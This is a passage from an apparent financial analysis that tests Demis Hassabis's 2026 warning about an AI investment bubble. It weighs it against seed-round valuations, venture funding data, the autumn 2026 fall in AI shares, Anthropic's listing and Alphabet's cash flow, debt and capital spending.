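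An optimist could answer that one success would be enough. If all four prices are fair, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that one of these companies becomes worth $500bn. That forecast is bold but not absurd, given how quickly Anthropic grew. The 2025 listings also understate how valuable AI companies can become, because the most valuable ones were still private.

The main disagreement is therefore about how much room the established laboratories will leave for newcomers. Hassabis expects three or four companies to capture most of the value, and anyone who agrees should put the chance well below one in five. The prices are acceptable to someone who thinks the next breakthrough could come from a small team with a different idea. Unconventional AI and Periodic Labs are easier to justify than Thinking Machines because they are not trying to beat the established laboratories at their main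 business.

### Biotechnology, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs

Biotechnology shows that companies without a product can be good investments. A new drug commonly takes a decade to reach patients, and only about one in ten of those that enter human trials ever reaches them. Moderna had no approved product when it listed on the stock market in December 2018, at a value of about $7.5bn. Two years later regulators authorised its Covid vaccine. In January 2022 Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells, launched with $3bn, more than Thinking Machines raised in its seed round.

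Biotechnology investors have some protections that AI investors lack. A patent can keep competitors away from a successful drug for years, while rivals can often match a new AI model within months. Large drug companies regularly buy promising drugs, so investors have past prices for comparison. Clinical trials also give investors a natural point at which to stop funding.

Funding a company in stages can save investors a lot of money because they can stop if the idea fails early. Suppose an idea has a 10% chance of working and needs $2bn in total, but the first $200m is enough to show whether it works. An investor who pays in two stages spends $200m and, if the idea works, another $1.8bn, for an average of $380m. An investor who pays the full $2bn at the start has a 90% chance of losing all of it, unless the founders return what they haven't spent.

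This is a stronger objection to giant seed rounds than the lack of a product, because it applies even if the valuation is fair. Founders can reply that some ideas in AI can't be tested for $200m, and that researchers won't leave secure jobs for a company that may run out of money within a year. Unconventional AI compromised by planning to raise its money in stages. Its $475m was the first part of a planned raise of up to $1bn, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation*.

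Hassabis's own company, DeepMind, is an awkward example for his warning because it had no commercial product when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400m to $650m. It had recently published research on a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Few people at Google would now call the purchase a mistake, but a rule against paying for talented researchers without a product would have prevented it.

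Hassabis could point out that Thinking Machines' valuation was about 18 to 30 times what Google paid for DeepMind, before adjusting for inflation. Google could also use DeepMind's research in a business that already made large profits. DeepMind made losses for years and earned its revenue from other Alphabet companies. As an independent start-up, it would have needed repeated rounds of outside funding, and its early investors might have done much worse. DeepMind is also one of the field's great successes, so it isn't evidence of how such purchases usually turn out.

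Isomorphic Labs is closer to the companies he criticised, because it took money from outside investors. It raised $600m in its first outside round in March 2025 without having tested a drug in people. But the year before, Eli Lilly and Novartis had agreed to pay it a combined $82.5m up front for joint research, and much more if the work succeeded. A company can therefore have evidence of earnings before it has a product, and it would be reasonable to ask AI start-ups for the same. Hassabis's criticism would then apply only to companies that no customer or partner has yet paid.

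### Start-ups funded in hot markets

*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, compares American start-ups that received their first venture funding in busy and quiet markets between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in busy markets were more likely to go bankrupt and less likely to list on a stock exchange. But the ones that did list had higher valuations on their first day of trading, and they went on to register more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

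Startups funded in a boom do better than usual when they succeed, which investor carelessness alone would not explain. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf concluded that investors also back riskier and more original ideas when money is plentiful, and they found the same pattern among the most experienced investment firms. An original idea usually needs several funding rounds before anyone knows whether it works. Investors avoid such ideas in a quiet market because even a good one may run out of money first, but in a hot market they can expect someone else to pay for the next round.

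This is the best evidence that some of the start-ups Hassabis criticised could turn out to be unusually valuable, but it doesn't show that their investors will do well. A company can list at a high valuation and still disappoint people who paid too much for its shares, and a few large successes may not make up for a larger number of failures. The companies in the study typically raised a few million dollars at first, so their results may not carry over to start-ups that have to become worth $50bn on average to repay their seed investors.

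For the same reason, these companies are vulnerable when the market cools. Investors can fund a long experiment because they expect others to keep funding it, and a company that plans years of research before selling anything depends on that expectation more than most. A large seed round postpones the problem. With $2bn in the bank and costs of $900m a year, Thinking Machines could last about two years without new money, while a company that had raised $200m for the same programme would have to find investors within three months.

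## Whether a correction followed

Hassabis told the Financial Times that there might be "corrections in some parts of the market", without giving a date or a size. Anyone who looks for a correction in 2026 will find one, so a fairer and stricter test is whether one affected the companies he was criticizing, which had raised very large sums before they had a product.

| What might happen | How well it would support him |
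|---|---|
| Several of these start-ups accept lower valuations, or sell for less than they raised | Strongly |
| New companies without a product raise much less money for a year or so | Strongly |
| One of these start-ups fails | Weakly, because many start-ups fail in any market |
| Listed AI shares fall | Only if "the market" includes companies with large revenues |
| These start-ups keep raising money from new investors at higher prices | It would count against him |

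### How prices fall among unlisted companies

A down round is the clearest sign of a correction, but founders and investors both have reasons to avoid one. Suppose a company last valued at $12bn needs another $1bn, and nobody will pay the old price on the usual terms. It can keep its headline pre-money valuation at $12bn by accepting worse terms, such as promising the new investors twice their money back before anyone else gets anything. If the company later sells for $3bn, the new investors take $2bn, whereas their 7.7% stake alone would have brought them $231m.

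Other signs of a correction are even harder to see. A company that fails to raise money usually keeps quiet about it and cuts costs. It may also sell itself to a larger company that mainly wants its staff, and everyone involved can describe the sale as a success even if the price is low. If the company raised $2bn and sells for $1.5bn, investors with the right to be repaid first lose a quarter of their money. Founders and employees get nothing for their shares, though the buyer may pay them well to stay.

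Investors also estimate what their stakes are worth between funding rounds, and can lower those values. But the estimates are judgements, so two funds can value the same shares differently. A venture firm that is about to ask pension funds for more money has a reason to delay lowering its estimates.

Valuations in new seed rounds should react fastest, since a new company has no earlier price to protect, but their average can mislead. Suppose investors back ten new AI laboratories, five at $1bn and five at $5bn. The next year they become more cautious and fund only the five strongest, at $4bn each. Prices for strong companies have dropped by a fifth and weak ones get nothing, yet the average valuation has risen from $3bn to $4bn. The number of rounds and the total raised are better guides.

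### Why a correction would appear late

A company with plenty of cash doesn't have to find out what investors now think it is worth. How long it can wait depends on its spending:

months of cash left = cash in the bank ÷ monthly spending beyond revenue

The table applies this to the six start-ups whose seed rounds came before the Davos interview. Each company's latest round up to January 2026 is assumed to pay for two years of operations, and founders are assumed to start looking for more funding six months before that money runs out. Neither assumption comes from the companies.

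| Company | Latest round up to January 2026 | Would need to start looking | Would run out of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | $2bn, April 2025 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn, July 2025 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Periodic Labs | $300m, September 2025 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Unconventional AI | $475m, December 2025 | June 2027 | December 2027 |
| Ricursive Intelligence | $300m, January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
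| Humans& | $480m, January 2026 | July 2027 | January 2028 |

On these assumptions, only SSI would have needed to start looking for funding by early December 2026, and none of the six would have run out of money. The absence of down rounds among them in 2026 would therefore be almost no evidence of whether Hassabis was right. A company may still raise money early because investors are keen or because it is spending faster than expected.

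### Venture funding after the interview

Total venture funding worldwide rose from $128.6bn in the last quarter of 2025 to $330.9bn in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). The previous record was $210.8bn, in the last quarter of 2021.

This rules out a general collapse in venture funding in early 2026, but it can't show what happened to seed rounds. Seed funding was roughly $36bn in 2025, or about $9bn a quarter. If all seed investment had stopped in early 2026, the $330.9bn total would have dropped by less than 3%. Very large rounds for older companies affect the total much more. The $50bn that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in January would alone equal a quarter of the increase. The quarter also began three weeks before the interview, and investors had probably agreed to many of its deals even earlier.

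Individual deals are better evidence. The $1bn seed round that David Silver was reportedly planning in February shows only that a founder thought such a price was possible. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a research company that by late October had raised $1bn in nine months at a $6bn valuation, with no product or customers.

In January, Humans& had about 20 employees and a valuation of $4.48bn, or about $224m per employee. The San Francisco company's valuation was $250m per employee if "a couple dozen" means 24. This is a crude measure, because investors are paying for a few particular researchers, not for headcount. The $1bn may also have come in more than one round. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that investors had become less willing to pay for a small team without a product. The article appeared before the worst falls in AI shares, so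 it can't show whether they stayed willing afterwards.

### Thinking Machines after January

Thinking Machines is the most useful company to follow because its $2bn seed round was the only one that matched what Hassabis described in the Financial Times. It had lost several founders by the time he spoke. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* reported that in November 2025 the company was seeking $5bn at a $50bn valuation.

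On 10 March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced its next backing, a "significant investment" of undisclosed size from Nvidia, a supplier. Under the partnership, Thinking Machines would install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so the company was planning for far more computing than its seed round could have paid for. This probably explains why it went back to investors well before the two years were up.

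In July Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download and adapt. According to the company's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 41 billion of them at a time. The company could no longer be accused of having no technology, but according to Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), it admitted that Inkling was not the best model available. The company presumably hopes to earn money when people pay to adapt the model on Tinker, its online service, since the download is free.

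By early September Thinking Machines was in talks to raise another round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that it would be at least $1bn, at a valuation of at least $40bn before the investment. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) cited a later report by The Information that raised the amount to between $5bn and $6bn, with about half from Nvidia. In November the company was still preparing to raise $5bn at a $40bn valuation, according to the Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко). A third of the team had left by then, some for Meta.

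If the deal goes through at $40bn before the new money, the company's valuation will have more than tripled from $12bn after the seed round. The seed investors' $2bn will have become about $6.7bn on paper. Anyone who stayed out in 2025 because the company had no product will have missed a gain of more than 200% in under two years.

The price is still lower than the company had hoped for. If the $50bn it sought in November 2025 was also a valuation before new money, it has lowered its request by 20%. If the $50bn included the $5bn it wanted to raise, the reduction is 11%. This will not count as a down round, because the company never sold shares at the higher price. A private company's value can therefore fall without any published valuation falling.

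The $40bn valuation is also less reliable than it seems because of who is likely to invest. The Information expected Accel to lead the round, and Bloomberg reported that Accel had already invested in the seed round. Leading the new round at a higher price would therefore raise the value of the stake Accel already owns. Nvidia is also an existing shareholder, and it gets part of its money back when Thinking Machines buys its chips. A large investment from an investor that owned no shares in the company and had nothing to sell to it would be much better evidence of its value.

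Thinking Machines would also have to become more valuable to justify a valuation of $40bn before the investment and $45bn after it. If, as before, new investors want a 20% annual return for five years and keep 60% of their stake after later rounds, the company would need an average value of about $187bn, compared with $50bn for its seed investors. That is equivalent to a 37% chance of being worth $500bn, up from 10% in the seed round. Since then, it has released a model that it doesn't consider the best and lost a third of its staff. Nvidia's support and the planned computing capacity improve its chances, but probably not by that much.

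### The fall in AI shares

The stock market had a correction in 2026, though mostly in companies very different from those Hassabis had warned about. The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 both closed at record highs on 6 October. AI shares then fell repeatedly during the rest of the month, and their worst day was 5 November, after the Democrats won control of Congress. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% that day, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and closed nearly 12% below its record.

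The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to fears that the new Congress would slow the construction of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could affect about 30% of the capacity that American companies were expected to add in 2028. Higher interest rates had also made it harder for smaller AI companies to borrow, and investors were already worried about whether AI spending would pay off.

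Losses varied greatly between companies. An index of semiconductor shares fell 12% that day, and the chipmaker AMD fell 17%. Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for much of their building from profits, each lost 2.2%. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips and rely heavily on outside money, had each lost at least half their value since 6 October.

Lenders were also worried about CoreWeave. The yearly price of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record 12.68% of the sum insured, or about $1.27m for $10m of debt. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, the insurance would pay out $6m, and the premium would be fair if the chance of default were about 21% a year. The true chance was probably lower, because sellers of such insurance also charge for taking the risk.

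Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November tested how much the public would pay for an AI laboratory. The company listed at $83 a share and raised $93.5bn, the most any company had raised in a listing. The next day the shares were trading at $87.28, about 10% below their first close. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company at about $1.6tn at that price, counting all the shares it might have to issue, or about 40 times the past year's sales.

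The disappointing start matters less than the overall valuation. Private investors had valued Anthropic at $183bn in September 2025, so even after the fall it was worth nearly nine times as much. Some of the increase came from new money the company raised, so each early share gained less than ninefold. The valuation is still the strongest evidence in 2026 against a general write-off of AI start-ups. In 2025, an optimist justifying a seed round had to cite other private valuations from the same boom, but by November 2026 they could cite a price at which thousands of people traded every day.

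That price has weaknesses of its own. It "assumes years of rapid growth", Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management told Reuters. Reuters also cited an estimate that index funds could buy as much as 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. These funds have to buy a company's shares when it joins the index they follow, whether or not the shares are cheap. Anthropic also had tens of billions of dollars in annual sales, so its success is a poor guide to what a team without a product is worth.

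On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, leaving it more than 10% below its October record, and the Nasdaq Composite lost the last of its gains for the year, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Turmoil in Nvidia's leadership had added to existing worries. ChinaTechNews.com's *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, came close to a bear market, usually defined as a fall of 20%.

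Prices recovered part of the loss in the following week. The Nasdaq-100 rose more than 6% on 23 November alone, and Anthropic, which had dropped below its offer price, climbed back above $83. The Nasdaq-100 ended the month at 27,065, down from an October peak of 31,361, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). It was still up 7.2% for the year. These figures imply that it had been up about 24% at the peak and had since lost roughly 70% of that gain.

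The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% on 4 December. Three days earlier, after AI shares had risen again, the technology analyst Luke Lango had said that sellers were "running out of ammunition", according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

The news that day was more relevant to AI companies' earnings than an election result. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50bn a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That implies a target of a little over $60bn. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within the day. Nvidia fell 7.8%, but it had other problems too. Senators had questioned Jensen Huang about AI chips that had ended up in China,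 and the company was expected to miss a deadline for its quarterly report.

The losses were less widespread than the drop in the indexes suggests. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more S&P 500 stocks were rising than falling on 4 December, even while the index was down 1.5%. A few AI companies are so large that they can pull the whole index down.

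Despite the autumn's losses, on 4 December the Nasdaq Composite was still 2.9% above its close on 23 January, just before the interview, and the S&P 500 was 5.5% above. An investor who sold everything because of the interview would have avoided those losses but also missed the larger gains that came before them.

A fall of this size also doesn't prove that shares had been in a bubble. Interest rates were rising, and the American government was paying about 5% a year to borrow for ten years. If investors required a return of 9% instead of 8%, the share in the earlier example, which pays $10 a year forever, would fall from $125 to $111. That 11% drop would count as a correction even if nobody expected the company to earn less. OpenAI's missed target is better evidence that investors had expected too much, though one weak quarter at one company is limited evidence.

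### How the fall could reach start-ups

Falling share prices can affect start-ups without revenue, but usually after a delay. Reuters reported that many AI companies have postponed planned listings until 2027. Venture funds get much of their money back through listings, and pension funds often reinvest what they receive in the next fund. If listings stop for a year, less money comes back, and venture firms eventually have less to invest.

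The value of successful AI companies also affects what investors will pay for new ones. If investors see a 10% chance that a start-up will become worth $500bn, that chance is worth $50bn before any adjustment for the wait. If shares in leading AI companies fall by a fifth and investors lower the possible value to $400bn, the chance is worth $40bn, a drop of 20% even though nothing has changed inside the start-up.

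Start-up funding can fall long after prices do, as happened with cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's price began falling in November 2021, but crypto start-ups still raised a great deal of money in 2022, and their funding dropped below $10bn only in 2023. If AI start-ups followed a similar course, a fall in share prices that began in October 2026 would not clearly affect their funding until well into 2027. The comparison is loose, because AI companies have far more paying customers than crypto companies had.

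### Was Hassabis wrong, early or right?

The simplest argument against Hassabis's warning is that, for most of 2026, investors kept backing the kind of funding rounds he had called unsustainable. They put a record amount into start-ups in the quarter he spoke, valued another small laboratory without a product at $6bn, and were discussing more than three times the previous valuation for the company that best fitted his description.

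Hassabis may have been early, since overheated industries often keep rising for a while before they crash. But the same defence could be made for any forecast without a date, so it needs a time limit. Assuming each had enough cash for two years, all six start-ups in the earlier table will have had to raise money, earn it or sell themselves by January 2028. If most of them have raised money by then at higher prices, from investors who are not also their suppliers, he was wrong about this group of companies.

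A more favourable view is that weaker companies were already losing ground, though this didn't show in total funding. Thinking Machines had to seek less money, lost a third of its team, and was relying on a chip supplier for about half of its next round. In the stock market, investors punished companies that depended on outside money, such as CoreWeave, much more than those that could fund their spending from profits. This fits Hassabis's insistence that only parts of the market were in trouble.

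But this is weak evidence of a correction in start-ups. A company that more than triples in value has not had a correction, even if it wanted a higher valuation. Staff left Thinking Machines partly because rivals offered them so much money, which is a sign of intense competition for researchers. CoreWeave and Nebius had customers and data centres, so their losses don't show that investors had turned against companies without a product.

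Taken literally, Hassabis's forecast came true in November, when falling AI shares had put both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq in a correction. He deserves little credit for this, because a warning that some prices might fall, with no time limit, was always likely to come true. The S&P 500 had also had a correction in March 2025.

Hassabis's claim about start-ups that raise billions on the strength of their team had not come true by 5 December 2026. It had not really been tested either, because the known deals were made before the worst of the autumn's losses and most of the companies did not yet need more money. The first test may be Thinking Machines' funding round. If the company completes it at a valuation of $40bn or more, with a large share of the money from new investors who don't sell it chips, Hassabis's warning will look weaker than it did in January. A much lower valuation would make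 it harder for other start-ups to defend their own.

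## Whether Google's own business could carry it through

When Hassabis told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Google would be fine if the bubble burst, Google could pay for its AI work from its own profits. By the autumn, its parent company, Alphabet, was spending more cash than it brought in and selling shares and bonds to cover the difference. His reassurance therefore needs checking against these later figures.

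"Fine" could mean at least four things:

| What "fine" could mean | What would prove it wrong | Support in Hassabis's words |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet stays solvent and profitable | It makes lasting losses or can't pay its debts | Strong, because this is the plainest reading |
| It can keep paying for AI as planned | It has to cut its AI spending | Some, because his reasons concern where the money comes from |
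| It does better than its rivals | Rivals come out of the crash stronger | None in the Financial Times, but he made this claim on Hard Fork |
| Its shareholders don't lose money | The share price falls and stays down | None |

Alphabet can protect its solvency by cutting its AI spending, but it would then no longer be funding AI as planned. A solvent company can also be a bad investment. Microsoft remained highly profitable after the dot-com crash, but its share price took almost 17 years to pass its 1999 peak.

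Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, had told the BBC in November 2025 that no company would be immune if an AI bubble burst, "including us". His remark contradicts Hassabis's only if Hassabis meant that Google would be unaffected, since a company can lose customers in a crash and still survive. Alphabet shareholders would still find Pichai's remark more worrying than Hassabis's. Pichai answers to those shareholders, so he has more reason to avoid a promise they could later hold against him.

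### Alphabet's finances when he spoke

Alphabet reported its 2025 results on 4 February 2026, eleven days after the interview. The figures below come from the company's transcript, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Operating cash flow is the cash the business brings in before capital expenditure.

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $403bn |
| Operating cash flow | $164.7bn |
| Capital expenditure | $91.4bn |
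| Free cash flow | $73.3bn |
| Cash and marketable securities, end of year | $126.8bn |
| Long-term debt, end of year | $46.5bn |

Alphabet could have repaid all its long-term debt and kept about $80bn. If its businesses had stopped bringing in cash, its savings would have paid for 16 months of capital expenditure at the 2025 rate. On these figures, Hassabis's claim looks very safe.

But on the same call Pichai said Alphabet would raise its capital expenditure to between $175bn and $185bn in 2026, about twice the 2025 level. Operating cash flow would have to grow by 9% to cover the middle of that range. Alphabet was already planning to spend nearly all the cash its businesses brought in, so the $73.3bn surplus was a poor guide to 2026.

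One analyst asked Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, whether Alphabet aimed for a particular level of operating income or free cash flow. She described how the company compares investment proposals and said it wanted to keep its finances very healthy, but she named no minimum. When asked what kept him up at night, Pichai said his main worry was computing capacity, including the power, land and supplies Google needed to meet demand. He expected shortages to last all year. Managers who worry about too little capacity are likely to order more, which leaves the company more exposed if demand falls.

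### His three reasons

Across the Financial Times interview and his December conversation with Hannah Fry, Hassabis gave three reasons for his confidence. Google's existing products earn large profits, Google can add AI to those products and make the business more productive, and it has its own AI chips.

Alphabet's profits are large. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) put operating income (profit before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments) at $40.6bn for the third quarter of 2026, up 30% in a year, on revenue of $127.6bn, up 25%. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made $39.2bn of operating income, and the cloud business made $11.1bn, three times as much as a year earlier. Alphabet's other businesses and central costs reduced the total by about $9.7bn. Net income fell 24%, mainly because of paper losses on stakes in other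 companies.

Even these profits no longer cover the spending. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that capital expenditure in the quarter exceeded Google Services' operating income by about $12.2bn. Advertising also depends on the economy, though Google's revenue still grew in the recession year of 2009, and Alphabet's fell by only 2% in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic began. Neither downturn started in the technology industry, however, and an AI crash would hit some of Google's cloud customers at the same time as its advertisers.

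The evidence on adding AI to existing products is mixed. Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, and Pichai said Americans who used AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, were making twice as many daily queries in it as at its launch. In October 2026 he said total searches were growing faster than at any time in five years. But Search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, when analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut (2026), *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

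Alphabet's quarterly filing helps explain the slowdown. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people clicked on Google's own ads 8% more often than a year earlier, and advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together, these increases match the 12% growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of the year, so they must have grown faster than that in the first half. People were therefore searching more, but their clicks on ads weren't growing as fast.

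AI answers may be giving people less reason to click. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, described investors' fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". The extra searches may also be questions about homework or computer code, which never attracted many advertisers. In that case Google isn't losing sales, but it still pays for the computing. The published figures can't separate these explanations, partly because the click figures also cover Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store.

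Search's growth slowed, but it still brought in about $6.8bn more than in the same quarter of 2025. Google also has room to earn more from its AI products, since in February it was only beginning to test ads below the answers in AI Mode.

Alphabet said that it had cut the cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% per unit over 2025. Ashkenazi said that coding agents were writing about half of the company's code, which engineers then reviewed. But operating expenses rose 29% in the last quarter of 2025, while revenue rose 18%. A one-off $2.1bn charge related to Waymo accounts for part of the difference. Google seems to have used its efficiency gains mostly to do more rather than spend less. In a crash, it could use them to cut spending instead, but the gains alone would not make up for a large loss of revenue.

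### What Google's own chips are worth in a crash

Google has developed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade. It avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them, although it has to pay for design and manufacturing. Suppose a unit of AI computing costs Google 70 cents and a rival $1, and both sell it for $1.20. If a crash cuts the price to 80 cents, Google still makes 10 cents per unit, while the rival loses 20 cents.

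The advantage is smaller for chips that companies have already bought. The rival can't get back what it paid for them, so it will keep them running as long as the price covers running costs such as electricity. If those come to 30 cents, the rival would still rather sell at 50 cents than switch the chips off. At that price Google wouldn't recover the full cost of its chips either. Cheap hardware helps most when companies are deciding whether to build more, and few companies would be considering that in a glut.

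Google also depends on other suppliers. On the February call, Pichai included Nvidia's chips in the range Google offers its cloud customers, and said Google would be among the first to offer the next generation. TPUs need memory chips too, and Hassabis had complained in Davos that these were scarce.

Google pays less for each unit of computing because it designs its own chips, but that doesn't limit how much computing it buys. Alphabet's capital expenditure still more than doubled in a year. The company has also started selling complete TPU systems to other companies, and its inventory grew from $2.4bn at the end of 2025 to $13.3bn in September 2026. Rijo noted that Alphabet did not explain the inventory increase in its results. If much of the inventory is TPU systems or parts for them, a fall in demand for AI would leave Google with hardware worth less than it cost.

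### How spending overtook cash in 2026

In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 spending plan to between $195bn and $205bn. The table shows its cash position over five quarters. The operating cash flows for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the nine-month total and the reported free cash flows.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $48.4bn | $24.0bn | +$24.5bn |
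| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $52.4bn | $27.9bn | +$24.6bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | $45.8bn | $35.7bn | +$10.1bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $39.0bn | $44.9bn | −$5.9bn |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |

Alphabet's free cash flow was $33.5bn lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because the company chose to build faster rather than because its business weakened. Higher capital expenditure accounts for $27.4bn of the drop, or about four-fifths, and lower operating cash flow for the other $6.1bn.

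Some of the drop in operating cash flow may also be temporary. A company can record a sale before the customer pays, or pay for goods before it sells them, and both tie up cash. Rijo found that such timing differences used up $17.4bn in the quarter, after adding $3.8bn a year earlier. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4bn. Alphabet will get some of the money back when customers pay their bills, but it will recover what it spent on inventory only if it sells the goods.

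Alphabet covered the gap by selling shares and bonds. In June it raised $84.8bn by selling equity, including $10bn to Berkshire Hathaway. If all of this equity had been ordinary shares, it would have amounted to 1.7% of the company at the highest share price of the year to October, or 2.6% at the lowest. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7bn of bonds and $12.4bn of shares. It bought back no shares that quarter, after spending $5.5bn on buybacks in the last quarter of 2025.

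Alphabet's debt also grew quickly. Saran (2026), in *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments*, put it at $100bn in July. Long-term debt was $125.1bn at the end of September, up from $21.6bn a year earlier, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 365 Points on Big Alphabet Miss*. In January, Google's low borrowing had been one of the best reasons to believe Hassabis.

The debt is still small for a company this profitable. At an illustrative rate of 5.5%, interest on $125.1bn would cost $6.9bn a year, or about 4% of annualized third-quarter operating income. Alphabet could repay the debt with about nine months of operating income.

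Depreciation will reduce profits more than interest does. It spreads the cost of a server or building over its working life, starting only when the asset is ready to use. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, found that Alphabet had $145.3bn of assets that weren't yet in service. If 60% of that is servers that last six years and the rest is buildings that last 25, putting them into service would raise depreciation by about $4.2bn a quarter, or a tenth of operating income. The charge would continue even if the customers disappeared, but on its own it would be far too small to push Alphabet into a loss.

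Alphabet therefore looks solvent by a wide margin, but whether it can keep paying for AI as planned is much less clear. To meet its 2026 plan, it has to spend between $63bn and $73bn in the fourth quarter. Gerut put expected 2027 spending at $300bn. Operating cash flow in the 12 months to September was about $179.5bn. If it grew by 13%, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would reach about $203bn. That would be $97bn less than the expected spending, a gap larger than the amount Alphabet raised in June.

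Luke Lango, in a note on the results that Gerut quoted, thought Alphabet's difficulty was funding the build-out, not finding customers for it. The 103% rise in third-quarter cloud revenue supports him. But in a crash, customers might cut their orders just as the investors who now buy Alphabet's shares and bonds asked for better terms. With its profits, Alphabet could probably still borrow $97bn, but it would have to decide whether building data centres was still worth the interest.

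### What shareholders lost

Investors had started to worry about the spending by the summer. Alphabet's second-quarter revenue beat analysts' expectations by 2.2%, but the shares dipped because free cash flow had turned negative and the company had raised its spending forecast, according to Kataria (2026) in *Alphabet postQ*.

The reaction to the third-quarter results was far worse. Class A shares closed at $324.89 on 28 October, shortly before Alphabet published the results. 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reported them down 10.5% at $290.91 in after-hours trading. The shares closed down 12.6% on 29 October, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years earlier, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). That implies a closing price of about $284. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) put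 the loss of market value at nearly $500bn.

The general market can't explain this fall. The S&P 500 fell only 0.3% that day, and four out of five of its shares rose. After the same market adjustment as for the Monday after the Davos interview, the abnormal return is about −12.3 percentage points. That is around 11 times the usual daily variation in Alphabet's share price in January, though the shares had probably become more volatile since then.

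Analysts disagreed about the main cause. Ygal Arounian of the investment firm Wedbush thought the slowdown in Search mattered most, but still recommended the shares. Others pointed to the spending. The slowdown and the spending are both relevant to Hassabis's claim because he expected Search and the other existing products to pay for AI.

Alphabet's share price fell about 13% between the close on 23 January, just before the interview appeared, and 29 October. The S&P 500 rose almost 12% over the same period. Alphabet's shares were by then 30% below $408.61, their highest price in the year to 28 October.

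These losses came after a single disappointing quarter in which the company was still very profitable, and a crash could do more damage. Without the paper losses on its investments, Alphabet earned $2.67 per share in the third quarter, or $10.68 at a yearly rate. At $284, investors were paying about 27 times those earnings. If they would pay only 20 times, the price would be about $214, a quarter lower, even if profits didn't change. If profits also fell by 20%, it would be about $171, or 40% lower. Alphabet would still be making tens of billions of dollars a year, so Hassabis could truthfully say the company was fine.

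### A stress test on the third-quarter figures

The stress test in the table starts with Alphabet's cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 and changes operating cash flow, capital expenditure or both to show how well the company would cope with bad news. Planned spending for the fourth quarter is the midpoint of the range that Alphabet's forecast implies. Some results differ slightly from what the rounded figures beside them would give.

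| Case, for one quarter | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Spending returns to its level a year earlier | $42.3bn | $24.0bn | +$18.3bn |
| Operating cash flow falls 20%, spending stays the same | $33.8bn | $51.4bn | −$17.5bn |
| Operating cash flow falls 20%, spending returns to its level a year earlier | $33.8bn | $24.0bn | +$9.9bn |
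| Spending rises to the fourth-quarter plan | $42.3bn | $68.0bn | −$25.8bn |
| Operating cash flow falls 20%, spending rises to the plan | $33.8bn | $68.0bn | −$34.2bn |

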